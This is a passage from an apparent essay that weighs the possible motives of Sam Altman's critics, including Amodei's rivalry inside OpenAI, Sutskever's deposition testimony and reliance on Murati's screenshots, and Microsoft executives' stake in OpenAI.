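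The usual reply to the argument from rivalry is that the notes came first. Amodei probably wrote the sentence at OpenAI, and if so, he had no competing company to promote and no merger to hope for. That would rule out a commercial motive but not rivalry, because he was already competing for authority inside OpenAI. In a section of his memos headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", Sutskever faults Altman for failing to take a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that "they were not fair" and Altman should have rejected them outright. The New Yorker pairs Sutskever's verdict on Altman with Amodei's, but Sutskever thought part of Altman's failing was not standing up to Amodei.

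Other people reached similar conclusions, though not always independently. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his main memo came from Murati, so his evidence overlaps a good deal with hers. He had not checked her accounts with several of the people they concerned, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Both have since started AI companies, so they too could gain from doubts about Altman. But damaging Altman could also cost Sutskever money. He said in the deposition that his financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

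The same is true of some critics who never worked at OpenAI. Farrow told The Verge that a senior Microsoft executive saw a small but real chance that people would one day remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried. Farrow called others at the company and found that many shared the concern. Microsoft stands to lose billions of dollars if OpenAI fails, so its executives have good reason to want Altman to be trustworthy. They were also disputing with OpenAI at the time whether OpenAI's new deal with Amazon broke Microsoft's exclusive rights.
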